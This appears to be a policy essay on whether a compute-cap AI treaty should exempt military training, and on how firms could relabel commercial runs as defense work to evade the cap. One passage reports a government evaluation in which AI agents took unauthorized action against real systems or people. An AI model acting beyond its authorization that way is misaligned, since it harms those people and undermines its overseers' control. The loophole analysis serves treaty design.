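The fourth case is a problem for any treaty that relies on penalties. A larger prize raises *L* as well as *G*, because the company has more to lose, but the required chance of an adverse ruling still approaches certainty. Some people at AI companies think the first developer to reach a certain level of capability will have an enormous advantage. Refusing the exemption before training starts would work better against them than punishing them later.

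In the last case, the treaty bars the company from selling an exempt model to civilians. *G* might then fall to $0.8 billion, made up of defense income and the value of what the company learns from the run. That is less than the cost of defense status, so relabeling loses money even at *p* = 0, when nobody would ever challenge it.

A government that wanted the model enough could still make the run worthwhile. The company is $200 million short, so a second contract worth the full ceiling of the one in the example would bring it to break-even if it were all profit. But the government would then be paying extra for a model that only it could use, which is much closer to what a military exemption is for.

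### The cost of defense status

Security rules could account for much of *S*. A company doing classified work needs approved data centers and staff with security clearances. Many of its researchers may be unable to get clearances because they are foreign citizens. Moving to an approved site at short notice would be expensive. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, and Nolan reports that the company mainly blames computing power bought under short-term commitments.

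Procurement rules used to be another large obstacle. For his doctoral thesis, *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms about selling to the Pentagon. They found it an attractive customer, but its contract law and buying procedures were among the biggest obstacles. Bowne recommended greater use of other transaction agreements, which are more flexible. The Pentagon used them for all four frontier AI awards in 2025, so it has already reduced this obstacle.

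A company might also lose customers, especially abroad. In June 2026, during a standoff between Anthropic and the Trump administration, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear that the same kind of government order would cost it billions. He also said that foreign customers might switch to domestic suppliers. He noted that China has its own models but Europe has no real equivalent, so European customers might complain and stay. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, losing 1.5% of sales for a year would reduce revenue by about $1 billion and profit by less.

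Finally, the company gives up some control. A defense ministry that has declared a model vital to national security is bound to care who else uses it. It could delay the public release, object to particular foreign buyers, or demand changes to the model's behavior. Investors already have reason to worry about this kind of relationship. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that Anthropic's share filing lists the Pentagon among the risks to its business.

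Treaty drafters cannot rely on these costs, however, because the government that wants the run also sets most of them. It could approve the company's existing data center, clear its staff quickly and leave the model's sales unrestricted. *S* might then be a few million dollars in legal fees. With *S* at zero and the other figures unchanged, *p* would have to exceed 83% to deter the company. If the treaty required secure sites and restricted sales for every exempt run, the government could not waive those costs.

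### Why rivals may tolerate relabeling

Suppose two rival states have signed the treaty. Each can enforce the cap strictly against its own companies or tolerate relabeling. The table gives invented values, on an arbitrary scale, for one state. The other faces the same choice.

| | Rival enforces | Rival tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| State enforces | 10 | 0 |
| State tolerates | 8 | 3 |

Both states do best when both enforce the cap, because neither then has to fear the other's larger models. The worst result for a state is to hold its own companies to the cap while its rival's companies exceed it. If a state expects its rival to enforce, it should enforce too, which gets it 10 instead of 8. If it expects its rival to tolerate relabeling, it should do the same, which gets it 3 instead of 0.

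The result depends on *e*, the chance that the rival enforces. Enforcing is worth 10*e* on average, and tolerating is worth 8*e* + 3(1 − *e*), so enforcing is better only when *e* is above 60%. Two governments that would both prefer a working cap could end up with a useless one if each thought the other was only 50% likely to enforce. If a state valued being the only one over the cap at 12 instead of 8, tolerating would be better for it at any value of *e*.

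Military secrecy makes that confidence hard to reach. A government can see that its rival has declared three exempt runs, but it cannot easily learn whether the models were for the armed forces or for sale. It may well assume they were for sale, particularly if it has relabeled a run itself.

Tolerance also lowers *p*. A state that relabels its own runs has little reason to challenge its rival's, because the rival could use the same arguments in reply. With fewer challenges, companies in both countries face less risk, so more of them will ask for the exemption. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, see a similar weakness in standards that each country enforces itself, which they consider less viable where there is a race to the bottom.

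American politicians already use competition with China to argue for fewer limits on AI infrastructure. In These Times' *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, which is critical of the data center boom, quotes Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, as saying that states have an obligation to allow data centers rather than refuse them and "let China win." An official deciding whether to exempt a training run could make the same argument.

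### Five routes to the label

The most thorough way to relabel a run is to sign a defense contract for all of it, under which the government orders a model and the company trains it. If the government pays the full cost and keeps the parameters, this is ordinary defense procurement. It becomes relabeling when the government pays a token amount and the company keeps a model it can sell. With $5 billion in profit at stake, the company in the example could charge the government nothing for the $560 million run and still profit. The contract's title would be accurate, so a reviewer would have to examine the price and the rights to the model to detect the relabeling.

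A company could acquire the label more cheaply by attaching a small defense deliverable to a commercial run. It could promise the ministry a required score on a military test, a report on military uses, or a version of the model trained further on military data. Further training on 10 billion tokens of classified text would cost about $56,000 at $2 per chip-hour. The deliverable might be useful, but it would account for one ten-thousandth of the computation, and the exemption would cover all of it.

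A company could also wait and rely on retroactive reclassification if another state challenges the run, so that it pays for defense status only if challenged. Suppose that the chance of a challenge is 50% and that half of all challenges succeed. Using the first set of invented figures, a company that obtains the label in advance expects to pay 1 + 0.25 × 6 = $2.5 billion, while one that waits expects to pay 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 6) = $2 billion. Waiting would be more expensive only if late claims failed more than two-thirds of the time.

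The fourth route gets around a ban on selling the exempt model. The company keeps the model on defense work, as the treaty requires, but transfers its abilities to a civilian product. One method is distillation, in which the company trains a civilian model on the exempt model's answers. The civilian run can stay below the cap because much of the compute-intensive learning already happened in the exempt run. The exempt model could also grade the civilian model's attempts during reinforcement learning, or help the company's researchers write better training code.

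This route could easily undo the effect of the ban. In the invented figures, the ban reduces *G* from $5 billion to $0.8 billion. To cover the cost of defense status, the company needs to recover only $0.2 billion, about 5% of the $4.2 billion it lost. A civilian model slightly improved by learning from the exempt one might be enough.

The remaining way to acquire a defense label is to move the training run to a military site. A run on an army base looks like a military project, and officials can cite the base's security rules as a reason to keep foreign inspectors out. The US armed services have been making such sites available to private companies since 2025, for reasons unrelated to a treaty.

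### Commercial data centers on military land

In July 2025, President Trump ordered the military to find sites on its bases suitable for data centers and lease them to private developers. The military branches have since made four main announcements.

| Date | Service | Sites | What the service did |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Air Force | Five bases in Arizona, California, Georgia, New Jersey and Tennessee | Invited lease proposals |
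| March 2026 | Army | Fort Bliss, Texas, and Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Chose two companies for exclusive negotiations |
| April 2026 | Air Force | Three bases in Alaska | Invited proposals for up to 12 data centers |
| November 2026 | Army | Nine bases in nine states | Invited proposals, due January 18, 2027 |

Mesch (2025), in *Air Force planning to lease land at bases*, reported that the Air Force openly offered its first leases for commercial rather than military developments, although it might buy something from them. According to Edwards Air Force Base's official FAQ, *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?*, private companies would finance, own and operate the data centers, which "will primarily support commercial use." The Air Force neither required nor guaranteed that it would use them. Where possible, it would move the base's fence so that workers could enter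 and leave without passing through military security.

The Air Force wanted rent, in cash or in kind, and first refusal on the developer's electricity if the grid failed. Backup power benefits a base, but it is unrelated to what the chips compute.

By April 2026, the program had reached Alaska (*Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*, Air & Space Forces Magazine). *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that in its latest offer, the Army would prefer proposals that pair commercial data centers with power plants, would consider power plants alone, and will reject data centers alone. The leases would last 25 years, and each site would have to be able to restore power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days.

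The Army has described its data centers in more military terms. In the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), Secretary of the Army Dan Driscoll calls them "a critical resource" for the service's AI strategy. The announcement also describes the projects as commercial, with the companies responsible for all the financing. The investment firm Carlyle would build on about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and CyrusOne, a data center company, on about 1,201 acres at Dugway.

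The Fort Bliss project deserves the closest attention. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that it would need 3 gigawatts of electricity by 2029, slightly more than the local utility's total generating capacity. Carlyle would use most of the project's capacity for its own business, and the military would have a more secure portion. David Fitzgerald, a deputy undersecretary of the Army, nevertheless called the project a strategic priority for the entire department.

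That is far more computing power than the example run requires. If each H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the roughly 100 megawatts planned for the first phase at Fort Bliss in 2027 could power about 70,000 chips. Those chips would finish the run in five and a half months. The full 3 gigawatts could power about 2 million chips and finish it in less than a week. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the real times would be shorter.

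Construction is at an early stage. In These Times counts at least a dozen bases that the military has identified as possible sites. Most are still proposals, but two are deals, including one at Fort Bliss, where the Army has leased the land to Carlyle. None of the announcements names an AI developer that would train a model on a base, and nothing suggests that the services designed the leases to create a pretext.

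A government could still use these leases to label a run as defense work. If Carlyle rented its part of Fort Bliss to an AI company for a commercial run, the government could truthfully say that the company was training on Army land, in a facility the Army has described as critical to its strategy. A state challenging the exemption could cite the Air Force's statement that data centers on its bases are mainly for commercial use, or the lease, if it could get a copy. Given how these leases work, a data center's address should count for almost nothing as evidence that a run is military.

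### Would a determined state bother?

A state set on training a larger model could withdraw from the treaty or do the work in secret, so closing these routes may seem pointless. History gives this objection some support, since Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. A clause about labels will not stop a government that believes its survival depends on having the largest model.

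But most decisions to evade a treaty are less desperate than that, and relabeling has far fewer drawbacks than the alternatives. Withdrawal is public and slow, and it frees rivals from the cap, so the state loses the protection it gained by signing.

Secret training has different problems. The state would have to keep 100,000 H100s out of the inspectors' count, and on the assumptions used for Fort Bliss, those chips would draw about 140 megawatts for the four months of the example run. Employees might talk. The company would have trouble selling the model because customers and foreign governments would ask how it was made, although better algorithms are making it harder to infer the size of a run from a model's performance. Relabeling avoids these problems. The state doesn't have to hide the chips, the company can sell the model, and rivals remain bound by the cap while they dispute the exemption.

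Suppose, with figures that are also invented, that relabeling a run would cost a government $2 billion in diplomatic and other damage, training in secret would cost $10 billion, and withdrawing from the treaty would cost $20 billion. A government that values the run at $6 billion will relabel it if the treaty leaves room to do so, and will otherwise comply. A government that values the run at $30 billion will train in secret if it cannot relabel. Clauses against relabeling therefore lead governments to comply if they value the run at between $2 billion and $10 billion.

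Real governments may well fall into that range. The Pentagon largely replaced Claude within months, so it does not seem to have considered any single training run indispensable. That could change as models become more capable, or if a war began during a run.

Preventing states from relabeling runs as defense work would also help other states even when it didn't prevent a violation. A government that could no longer use the label would have to comply, hide the run or give notice that it was leaving the treaty, and notice would at least give its rivals time to respond. But if the exemption were too narrow, a state with a real military need could find it easier to leave. To keep such states in the treaty, negotiators would have to offer them a lawful way to train a defense model, on terms that a company with a commercial product to sell would not want.

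## Choosing whether the exemption covers training or only use

Armed forces can use AI without training models above a treaty's cap, so a military exemption does not have to cover training at all. Drafters have four main options:

- With no exemption, the cap applies to every training run, including those of the armed forces.
- A use-only exemption frees military use of AI from the treaty's other rules, but nobody may train a model above the cap.
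- A state-training exemption lets a government, but not a company, exceed the cap for military work.
- A defense-purpose exemption lets anyone exceed the cap if the run serves defense.

If the treaty has no exemption, or exempts only use, relabeling a training run is pointless because a defense label would not raise the training limit. Under a state-training exemption, a company would have to involve its government in the project or convincingly pretend to. A defense-purpose exemption requires only a connection to defense, which the largest developers already have.

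### A cap that binds the armed forces too

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues contains no military exemption. Each state would agree to stay within the training limits and to hold every entity in its jurisdiction to them, so a defense ministry, its contractors and a chatbot company would all face the same limits. If a developer exceeded them without authorization, the treaty's members would presume that it was trying to build superintelligence, whatever the run's stated purpose.

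At 10^27 FLOP, the example run is 1,000 times larger than the draft allows. The company's $200 million defense contract makes no difference.

Before starting a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a state must report it to the Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would administer the agreement, and supply the training code, the training data and an estimate of the FLOP. Inspectors representing the United States and China must then approve the run in writing at the data center, and either country's inspectors can refuse.

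The technical body can also grant exceptions, some of them above 10^24 FLOP. The draft mentions safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, but not military work, and it allows exceptions for anything else the body's director-general considers safe. The United States and China could each veto an exception. To get one for the example run, the United States would have to convince the director-general that the run was safe and persuade China not to object. Describing the run as a defense project would probably make both harder.

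A state claims an ordinary military exemption, and anyone who disagrees has to challenge the claim, perhaps while the chips are already running. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, the run cannot lawfully start if the technical body refuses or delays approval.

The draft would also restrict genuine military projects. The Pentagon's reported plan to train models on classified data would take about 10^23 FLOP if the Pentagon supplied 10 billion tokens, which is also the draft's limit on further training of models that predate the agreement. The draft would allow a slightly smaller project, but the Pentagon would have to give the technical body's staff supervised access to the surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the training data. The draft requires access logs and safeguards against copying, but these would not reassure many defense ministries.

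A state that found this intolerable could withdraw, but only after 12 months' notice, three times as long as Finke recommends. Before leaving, it would have to disable its large chip clusters or place them under outside control. A government at war would probably ignore both conditions.

### An exemption for the state's own training

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would leave military work to separate agreements. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whether countries, rather than individual companies, meet agreed standards of oversight. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. The proposal mentions a compute cap as a way to manage the risk from unprecedentedly large models, but does not set one.

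Its definition of civilian AI would create a state-training exemption if a treaty adopted it for a cap. The definition covers all AI except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive work, which includes defense and intelligence. A training run would therefore be exempt only if it had both state direction and a sensitive purpose. A weather model trained by a government agency would still be civilian because its purpose is not sensitive. A targeting model that a company trained on its own initiative to sell to an army would also be civilian because no state had directed the work.

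The example run is civilian on any ordinary reading of this definition, because the company decided to train the model, designed it and is paying for most of it. But the government could order the run by contract and put a defense official nominally in charge. Trager and colleagues do not specify how much control amounts to direct authority. They did not need to, since they were setting the scope of a proposal rather than drafting an exemption, but a treaty would need to specify it.

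The same proposal also distinguishes civilian from military AI by the "application context of the technology," which can give a different answer. Under this test, the company's speculative targeting model would be military even though no state had ordered it. The test may give no answer for the example run, because a base model has no single application when training starts. The company could point to its defense contract, a rival state could point to the planned chatbot, and both would be right. A drafter who borrows from this proposal should therefore use its wording about direct authority but not its wording about application.

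Certifying countries instead of companies creates another problem. The international organization would audit a national regulator's work, and the regulator might have no file on a training run that its government had classed as military.

In 2023, exempting state projects would have excluded very little AI development. Trager and colleagues cite estimates that the US government invested about $3 billion in AI in 2022, against $47 billion by American companies. A state-training exemption could change that balance, since only government projects could lawfully carry out very large runs. Governments could afford them. The combined $800 million ceiling of the Pentagon's four 2025 agreements would pay for the example run with $240 million left over. Limits with this exemption would therefore hinder companies developing products much more than governments seeking a model.

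### Exemptions in existing AI law

The European Union and the Council of Europe, a separate human rights organization with 46 member states, have both written military exemptions into their AI rules. Neither set of rules caps training, but a compute treaty could borrow the wording of either exemption.

Article 2 of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems insofar as companies or governments market, deploy or use them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes." According to the legal blog Verfassungsblog, negotiators settled on this exclusion in the final stages of their talks.

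The word "exclusively" matters most for general-purpose models, which nearly always have civilian uses as well. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, spells out what follows:

- If a company markets a system for both military and civilian purposes, the Act applies and the company must comply.
- An army can still use a system that a company marketed to civilians, and that military use is outside the Act.
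- If someone uses a military system for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to it.

The exemption in Article 2(3) refers only to AI systems, while other paragraphs of Article 2 also refer to models. The Act treats a general-purpose model as a component from which companies build systems. A chatbot made only for soldiers could therefore be exempt while its base model is not, if the company also sells that model to businesses.

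If a compute treaty used the same wording, the example run would not qualify for the exemption as long as the company planned to sell the model to civilians. But the wording would be much harder to apply to training than to products. Article 2 leaves research, testing and development outside the Act until a system or model goes on the market or into service. By then, a regulator can find out who its customers are. A compute cap applies before the model exists, so a reviewer would have to rely on the company's stated plans.

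A company could promise to serve only the military, train a model, and decide a year later to sell it to everyone. Under the EU's rules, it could still bring the product into compliance by testing and documenting it. If a treaty capped training, though, those steps could not undo a run that had already gone ten times over the cap.

Some critics doubt that the return to civilian rules will work even for products. One warns in Tech Policy Press' *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* that technology developed for defense could reach the public without having met the EU's standards.

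The Council of Europe's exemption is looser. Under Article 3 of its *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), a state need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests," if they are consistent with international law and respect democratic institutions. The convention excludes national defense entirely. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The European Commission (2025) describes the same three exclusions in the convention that governments began signing in September 2024.

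A project can be "related to" national security even if its commercial purpose is much larger. The exemption also covers training, because it applies to activities throughout an AI system's life. In its explanatory report on the convention, the Council of Europe (2024) includes building models and fine-tuning existing ones among those activities. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national security clause a "blanket exemption" and notes that it applies to any type of entity. If a compute treaty used this wording, the example run's defense contract would very likely exempt it from the cap.

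Both precedents are weaker than they look, because the EU and the Council of Europe had limited authority over military matters. Recital 24 cites the EU's founding treaty, which leaves national security to the member states, and adds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI. The Commission likewise attributes the convention's exclusion of defense to the Council of Europe's statute. A treaty between the major powers would not have this constraint. It would itself be the international law to which the EU deferred, so its drafters could not assume that another agreement would cover military models.

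The EU AI Act excludes national security but covers law enforcement and public security, and Verfassungsblog points out that national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. Drafters of a compute treaty could avoid some of this ambiguity by exempting only military work, but intelligence agencies would object and might well prevail.

The table applies each wording to the example run, as if it were part of the treaty with the 10^26 FLOP cap.

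| Wording | Could the example run exceed the cap? | What might change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| No exemption (Scher and colleagues) | No | An exception from the treaty body |
| Military use only | No | Nothing |
| Under the state's direct authority (Trager and colleagues) | Probably not | The government takes charge of the run |
| Military by application (Trager and colleagues) | Unclear | Agreement on which application counts |
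| Exclusively for defense (EU AI Act) | No | The company gives up civilian sales, or says it will |
| Related to national security (Council of Europe) | Very likely | A strict reading of "related to" |

### What a use-only exemption would give the armed forces

If a treaty only capped training, a use-only exemption would have no effect, because there would be no rules on use. A treaty with serious verification would probably include such rules. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors continuously monitor every large group of AI chips, including chips that only run finished models. A use-only exemption could let a defense ministry keep its use of models secret, as long as inspectors could still confirm that the chips were not training a new one.

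The commentary on the draft suggests that slow network cables could effectively confine a military data center to inference, because training with the methods of 2025 requires much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the models or the data. Reinforcement learning makes this limit less reliable, because much of its computation is inference used to generate attempts at a task.

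A use-only exemption would have been enough for all the publicly known work in the Pentagon's 2025 agreements. Companies can supply advice, prototypes and military versions of commercial models without training a new base model above the cap. Further training on classified data is small enough to fit under the cap if the developer leaves room for it. Some base models would already exceed the cap when the treaty took effect, but drafters could set a separate allowance for training them further, as Scher and colleagues do.

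The armed forces would give up the chance to have a larger model than anyone else. If every state complied, no rival would have one either. The sacrifice becomes serious if a rival cheats or never signs, and defense ministries have to plan for both possibilities.

### Whether to exempt training

The best argument for exempting military training is that the major powers may not sign otherwise. Scher and colleagues accept that the permanent members of the UN Security Council, among others, will join only if the agreement serves their national security and economic interests. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* describes the exclusions in the Council of Europe's treaty as the usual ones needed to satisfy many nations, even though that treaty didn't ask governments to limit the size of their models.

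Whether the concession is worth making depends on how much of the treaty survives it. Suppose that the major powers would sign a treaty without a training exemption with probability *a*, and one with the exemption with the higher probability *b*. If *k* is the share of the treaty's benefit that remains after the exemption, the concession is worthwhile when

*bk* > *a*, or *k* > *a*/*b*.

If the exemption raised the chance of signature from 30% to 60%, it would have to preserve more than half of the treaty's benefit to be worth including. An exemption for training with a defense purpose would probably preserve less than that, because almost any frontier run could qualify. An exemption for training by states might preserve enough, since companies do most large-scale training today, but it would preserve less if governments responded by taking over the largest runs.

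States have sometimes accepted numerical limits on their own armed forces. Scher and colleagues cite the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, under which the naval powers scrapped dozens of large warships, and the 1974 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Both treaties left the signatories with formidable forces, and a cap of 10^26 FLOP would similarly still allow states formidable models. Trager and colleagues are less hopeful about arms control, which they consider slow and often unsuccessful. They would start with civilian AI so that its regulation does not have to wait for a military agreement, and they expect experience with civilian inspections to help with military ones later.

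The other main argument for an exemption is that inspection would expose military secrets. That is a fair reason not to show foreign officials classified training data, but not a reason to allow larger training runs for the military than for anyone else. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could weigh, and sometimes x-ray, vehicles leaving former missile plants, but could not enter the plants. A compute treaty could similarly apply the same cap to everyone and inspect military sites less intrusively. Scher and colleagues' draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities, though they concede that unequal inspections could make the agreement look unfair.

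One argument against an exemption is that the danger from a model depends little on who ordered it. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and passes them on to every system built from it. Rules on use come too late to affect this. In the jurisdictions they studied, prohibitions dealt with what people do with AI nearly four times as often as with what a system can do, so enforcement has to wait until harm occurs.

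Government control offers limited protection against accidents. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, disclosed 19 events across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unauthorized action against real systems or people. Trager and colleagues warn that determined states can steal AI systems, so a military model might not stay under the control of the military that built it. They also expect competition between armed forces to be fiercer than between companies, and think it may lead states to take significant risks. That makes a secret military run above the cap more worrying than a commercial one of the same size.

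Much of the disagreement is over what the cap is for. If negotiators mainly want to keep powerful models away from criminals and careless businesses, they can tolerate a few classified models that never leave secure data centers. If they fear that a sufficiently capable model could escape human control, or give one state a decisive military advantage, exempting military training defeats the purpose of the treaty. Scher and colleagues wrote their draft because they feared losing control of AI, so a military exemption would make little sense in it.

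A cap such as 10^26 FLOP is chosen mostly to limit capability, so a use-only exemption is the better opening offer. It protects the secrecy of military operations, covers the defense work that is publicly known so far, and gives a company no reason to relabel a training run. If the major powers refuse it, negotiators could fall back on an exemption for state training runs that requires real government control and sets a higher but finite limit. They should not exempt every run "related to" defense, even to persuade a reluctant country to sign, because the company in the example could use that exemption on the day the treaty took effect.

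## Writing the test for a defense training run

If negotiators have to exempt some training, the treaty needs a test that separates defense runs from commercial ones. Drafters could base it on the government's stated purpose, on whether defense is the run's only purpose, or on whether defense is its main purpose. They could also look at who pays for the run, how the developer designed the model, and who controls it afterward.

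Applying these tests to the example run requires a few more assumptions. The run's defense contract resembles the Pentagon's 2025 agreements, with a ceiling of $200 million, $2 million obligated so far, and work that is mostly prototypes and advice. The company trains the model on general text, keeps its parameters, and plans to sell it to businesses as well as the armed forces.

### Stated, exclusive and main purpose

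Under a stated-purpose test, the example run qualifies as soon as the government declares that it serves defense. The declaration would be true, since the armed forces are a customer. The treaty can still use the declaration as a claim to check. 1 Crown Office Row, a London barristers' chambers, summarizes a British customs case about a certificate stating that imported goods were for military use. The certificate did not settle how customs should classify the goods. It was only the importer's assertion, which officials could verify afterward.

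An exclusive-purpose test, like the one in the EU AI Act, disqualifies the example run if the company plans civilian sales. But it can be too strict, because a ministry that trained a model to plan medical evacuations would lose the exemption by sharing it with civilian ambulance services.

A main-purpose test avoids that result by weighing the purposes against each other, but drafters would have to specify how to weigh them. In the earlier invented case, the company needed about $33 billion in sales to make its $5 billion profit. Even the full $200 million contract is only 0.6% of those sales, so the run is commercial if purpose is judged by revenue. The government could reply that revenue is the wrong measure, because preventing one attack would be worth more than any number of office subscriptions.

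EU customs law has a test of this kind for hardware. According to TaxLive's *GD European Land Systems*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a gun turret belongs in the tariff category for armored vehicles if it is "principally" intended for one. The Court also ruled that a national court must decide this from the turret's objective characteristics. A base model has few characteristics that point to one kind of buyer, so a reviewer would have to rely on sales forecasts and board papers.

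### The Article 346 cases

The Court of Justice has also ruled on governments that bought dual-use products, which have both civilian and military uses, under a defense exemption. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state take measures "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in the arms trade. The first half of the clause is largely self-judging, meaning that the state invoking it decides whether its conditions are met. The second half forbids measures that harm competition in products "not intended for specifically military purposes." The exemption also applies only to products on a list that the member states drew up in 1958 (Heuninckx 2014, *Scope and Application of Article 346*).

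Italy tested that limit by buying helicopters from a domestic manufacturer, Agusta, for years without inviting competing bids. The buyers included the fire brigades, coastguard, forestry corps and police. Italy argued that the exemption applied because the helicopters could also serve military purposes. The European Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2008), finding that the helicopters were "certainly for civilian use and possibly for military use." A state had to follow the ordinary rules when military use was "hardly certain," or when it supplied a military corps with helicopters for civilian work. The state claiming the exemption also had to prove that it applied.

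Italy also argued that producing the helicopters involved confidential information. The court answered that a government can require bidders to keep information confidential and still hold a competition.

The example run resembles those helicopters, but its government has a better case than Italy did because a signed defense contract makes some military use certain. The court considered a product of that sort four years later in *Insinööritoimisto InsTiimi Oy*, C-615/10 (2012). A Finnish public body had bought a tilting turntable for electromagnetic measurements without holding a competition. It bought the turntable for specifically military purposes, but the nature of the product also allowed largely similar civilian uses.

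Under the rule Heuninckx sets out for such products, the buyer must intend the product solely for military use, and the product's characteristics must show that it was specifically designed and developed for that use, possibly by substantially modifying a civilian one. The example run meets neither condition. But if a ministry later trained a copy of the model further on classified data and kept that copy for itself, the copy might well meet both. Applied to training, the rule would exempt the 10^23 FLOP of further training and leave the 10^27 FLOP base model subject to the cap.

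The court was even stricter about customs duties. It refused to let a state import dual-use material duty-free, whether or not the material was exclusively for military purposes (European Court of Justice, 2009). It reasoned partly that the state would save money at the expense of the members that paid. States that obey a compute cap could make the same complaint about a state that exempts its own companies.

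Italy's subsidies for helicopter research are a closer match to AI training, because the government was paying for development. The European Commission (2009) accepted that two projects were military and fell under the exemption, but found that they also affected the civilian market. According to HeliHub's *AgustaWestland to pay back Eu25 million in EU subsidies* (2011), the civilian aircraft were the AW139 helicopter and a version of the BA 609 tilt-rotor. The company had to repay the €25 million about eight years after the Commission opened its investigation in 2003. A subsidy can still be repaid after that long, but an AI model would be long obsolete and its developer would already have profited from it.

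Strict wording has not always produced strict results. After the 2008 judgment, the Commission thought Italy had not done enough and formally asked it to comply (Shephard Media's *European Commission requests Italy to comply with Court judgment*). National judges can also be more lenient, as in the Belgian ruling described in Loyens & Loeff's *Belgian State Council confirms wide discretion under Article 346 TFEU*. In Finland, the Supreme Administrative Court upheld a direct purchase of small arms on February 4, 2026, as Dittmar & Indrenius' *Recent trends in Finland's defence and security sector* reports. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) finds it curious that the Finnish judges read the 1958 list broadly while acknowledging that exceptions to EU law should be read narrowly. The judges also said that courts should not define a country's key security interests. Small arms are far more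 obviously military than a base model, but judges who take that view might also defer to a government on a training run.

### Share of funding

The result of a funding test depends on which figure the treaty counts, even though the test looks more objective because it produces a number. In the example, the $200 million ceiling is about 36% of the run's $560 million cost, and the $2 million obligated is about 0.4%. If the treaty required defense money to cover at least a quarter of a run's cost, the example would pass on the ceiling and fail on the obligated amount. A treaty should ignore the ceiling, because the government may never pay that much.

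The cost of the run is just as easy to manipulate. The table shows the same $200 million as a share of the cost of 280 million chip-hours at three hourly prices.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of the example run | Ceiling as a share |
|---|---|---|
| $0.90 (chip purchase only) | $252 million | 79% |
| $2 | $560 million | 36% |
| $3 | $840 million | 24% |

A company that owns its chips could use the lowest price for chip time, leave out electricity and staff costs, and report that defense money covered most of the run. The treaty would need to set a standard price or instead count the chip-hours the government bought.

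That would also deal with money that pays for something else. Suppose the Pentagon eventually paid the full $200 million, but $180 million went to prototypes, seminars and engineers' time. The remaining $20 million would cover under 4% of the run's cost. A company with an agreement like those of 2025 might have no records of this split. A treaty could refuse to count any payment that the government cannot trace to training.

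Even a perfect funding test could exempt a commercial run. The state could pay all $560 million and let the company sell the model, which would subsidize a commercial project. It could also pay the full price on paper and recover the money through discounts on other services. Full public funding is therefore a reasonable condition for an exemption, but it should not be sufficient.

### What "specially designed" could mean for a base model

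Export controls have relied on the phrase "specially designed" for decades, partly because it postpones deciding exactly which items to control. *EAR specially designed definition*, a public comment on US export rules, quotes minutes from a 1975 meeting of COCOM, the group through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. The American delegation said that COCOM had used the phrase where it was hard to define exactly which equipment it wanted to embargo.

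The current US rule for arms exports, the eCFR's *§ 120.41 Specially designed*, is more precise. An item can qualify if development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for the military performance that the rules control. Software for use in or with a defense article can also qualify. But the rule excludes software developed for general purposes, or for both military and civilian equipment, if documents from the time of development prove this, such as marketing plans, design papers and contracts.

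Under this test, the example run's base model would be general-purpose software, and the company's marketing plan would help prove it. However, exporters usually want to avoid the military label, while a company facing a compute cap would want it. A treaty that borrowed the rule should therefore reverse the burden of proof, so that the model counts as civilian unless documents from before the run show a specifically military design.

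According to the National Law Review, an older version of the US rule counted any item modified for use in military equipment, even minimally, as a defense article. The test should avoid that standard, because giving a commercial chatbot new refusal rules for military use might then turn it into a defense project.

In *Guidance on Specially Designed for Military Use* (French Ministry of Defence, 2022), European officials say that an item from an ordinary product line does not become specially designed for military use just because it meets military standards when tested. By the same rule, a commercial model would not qualify just because a contract sets it a target score on a military test. The guidance treats a radiation-hardened transistor differently from an ordinary one because the manufacturer designed it for a particular environment. Post-training on classified data changes a model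 in a comparable way, but it doesn't make the original base model military, just as hardening one transistor doesn't make the whole product line military.

A base model could still be specially designed if, for example, the developer trained it mainly on radar and sonar signals or built it to run on a submarine's limited hardware. The share of military text in the training data is a less reliable test. Ten billion classified tokens would be 0.01% of the 100 trillion in the earlier estimate, but a company could easily raise that share by repeating the documents or having another model write more like them.

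A more useful question is whether the company would have trained nearly the same model without the ministry. In the example run, it almost certainly would have. A reviewer could check by removing the military requirements from the training plan and seeing how much of the computation remained.

### Who controls the finished model

A control test concerns who holds the model's parameters, who decides who may use it, and who can order its deletion. In the example, the company controls all three, so the run fails. To pass, the company would have to hand over the model it wanted to sell. Relabeling would then lose money under the invented figures given earlier.

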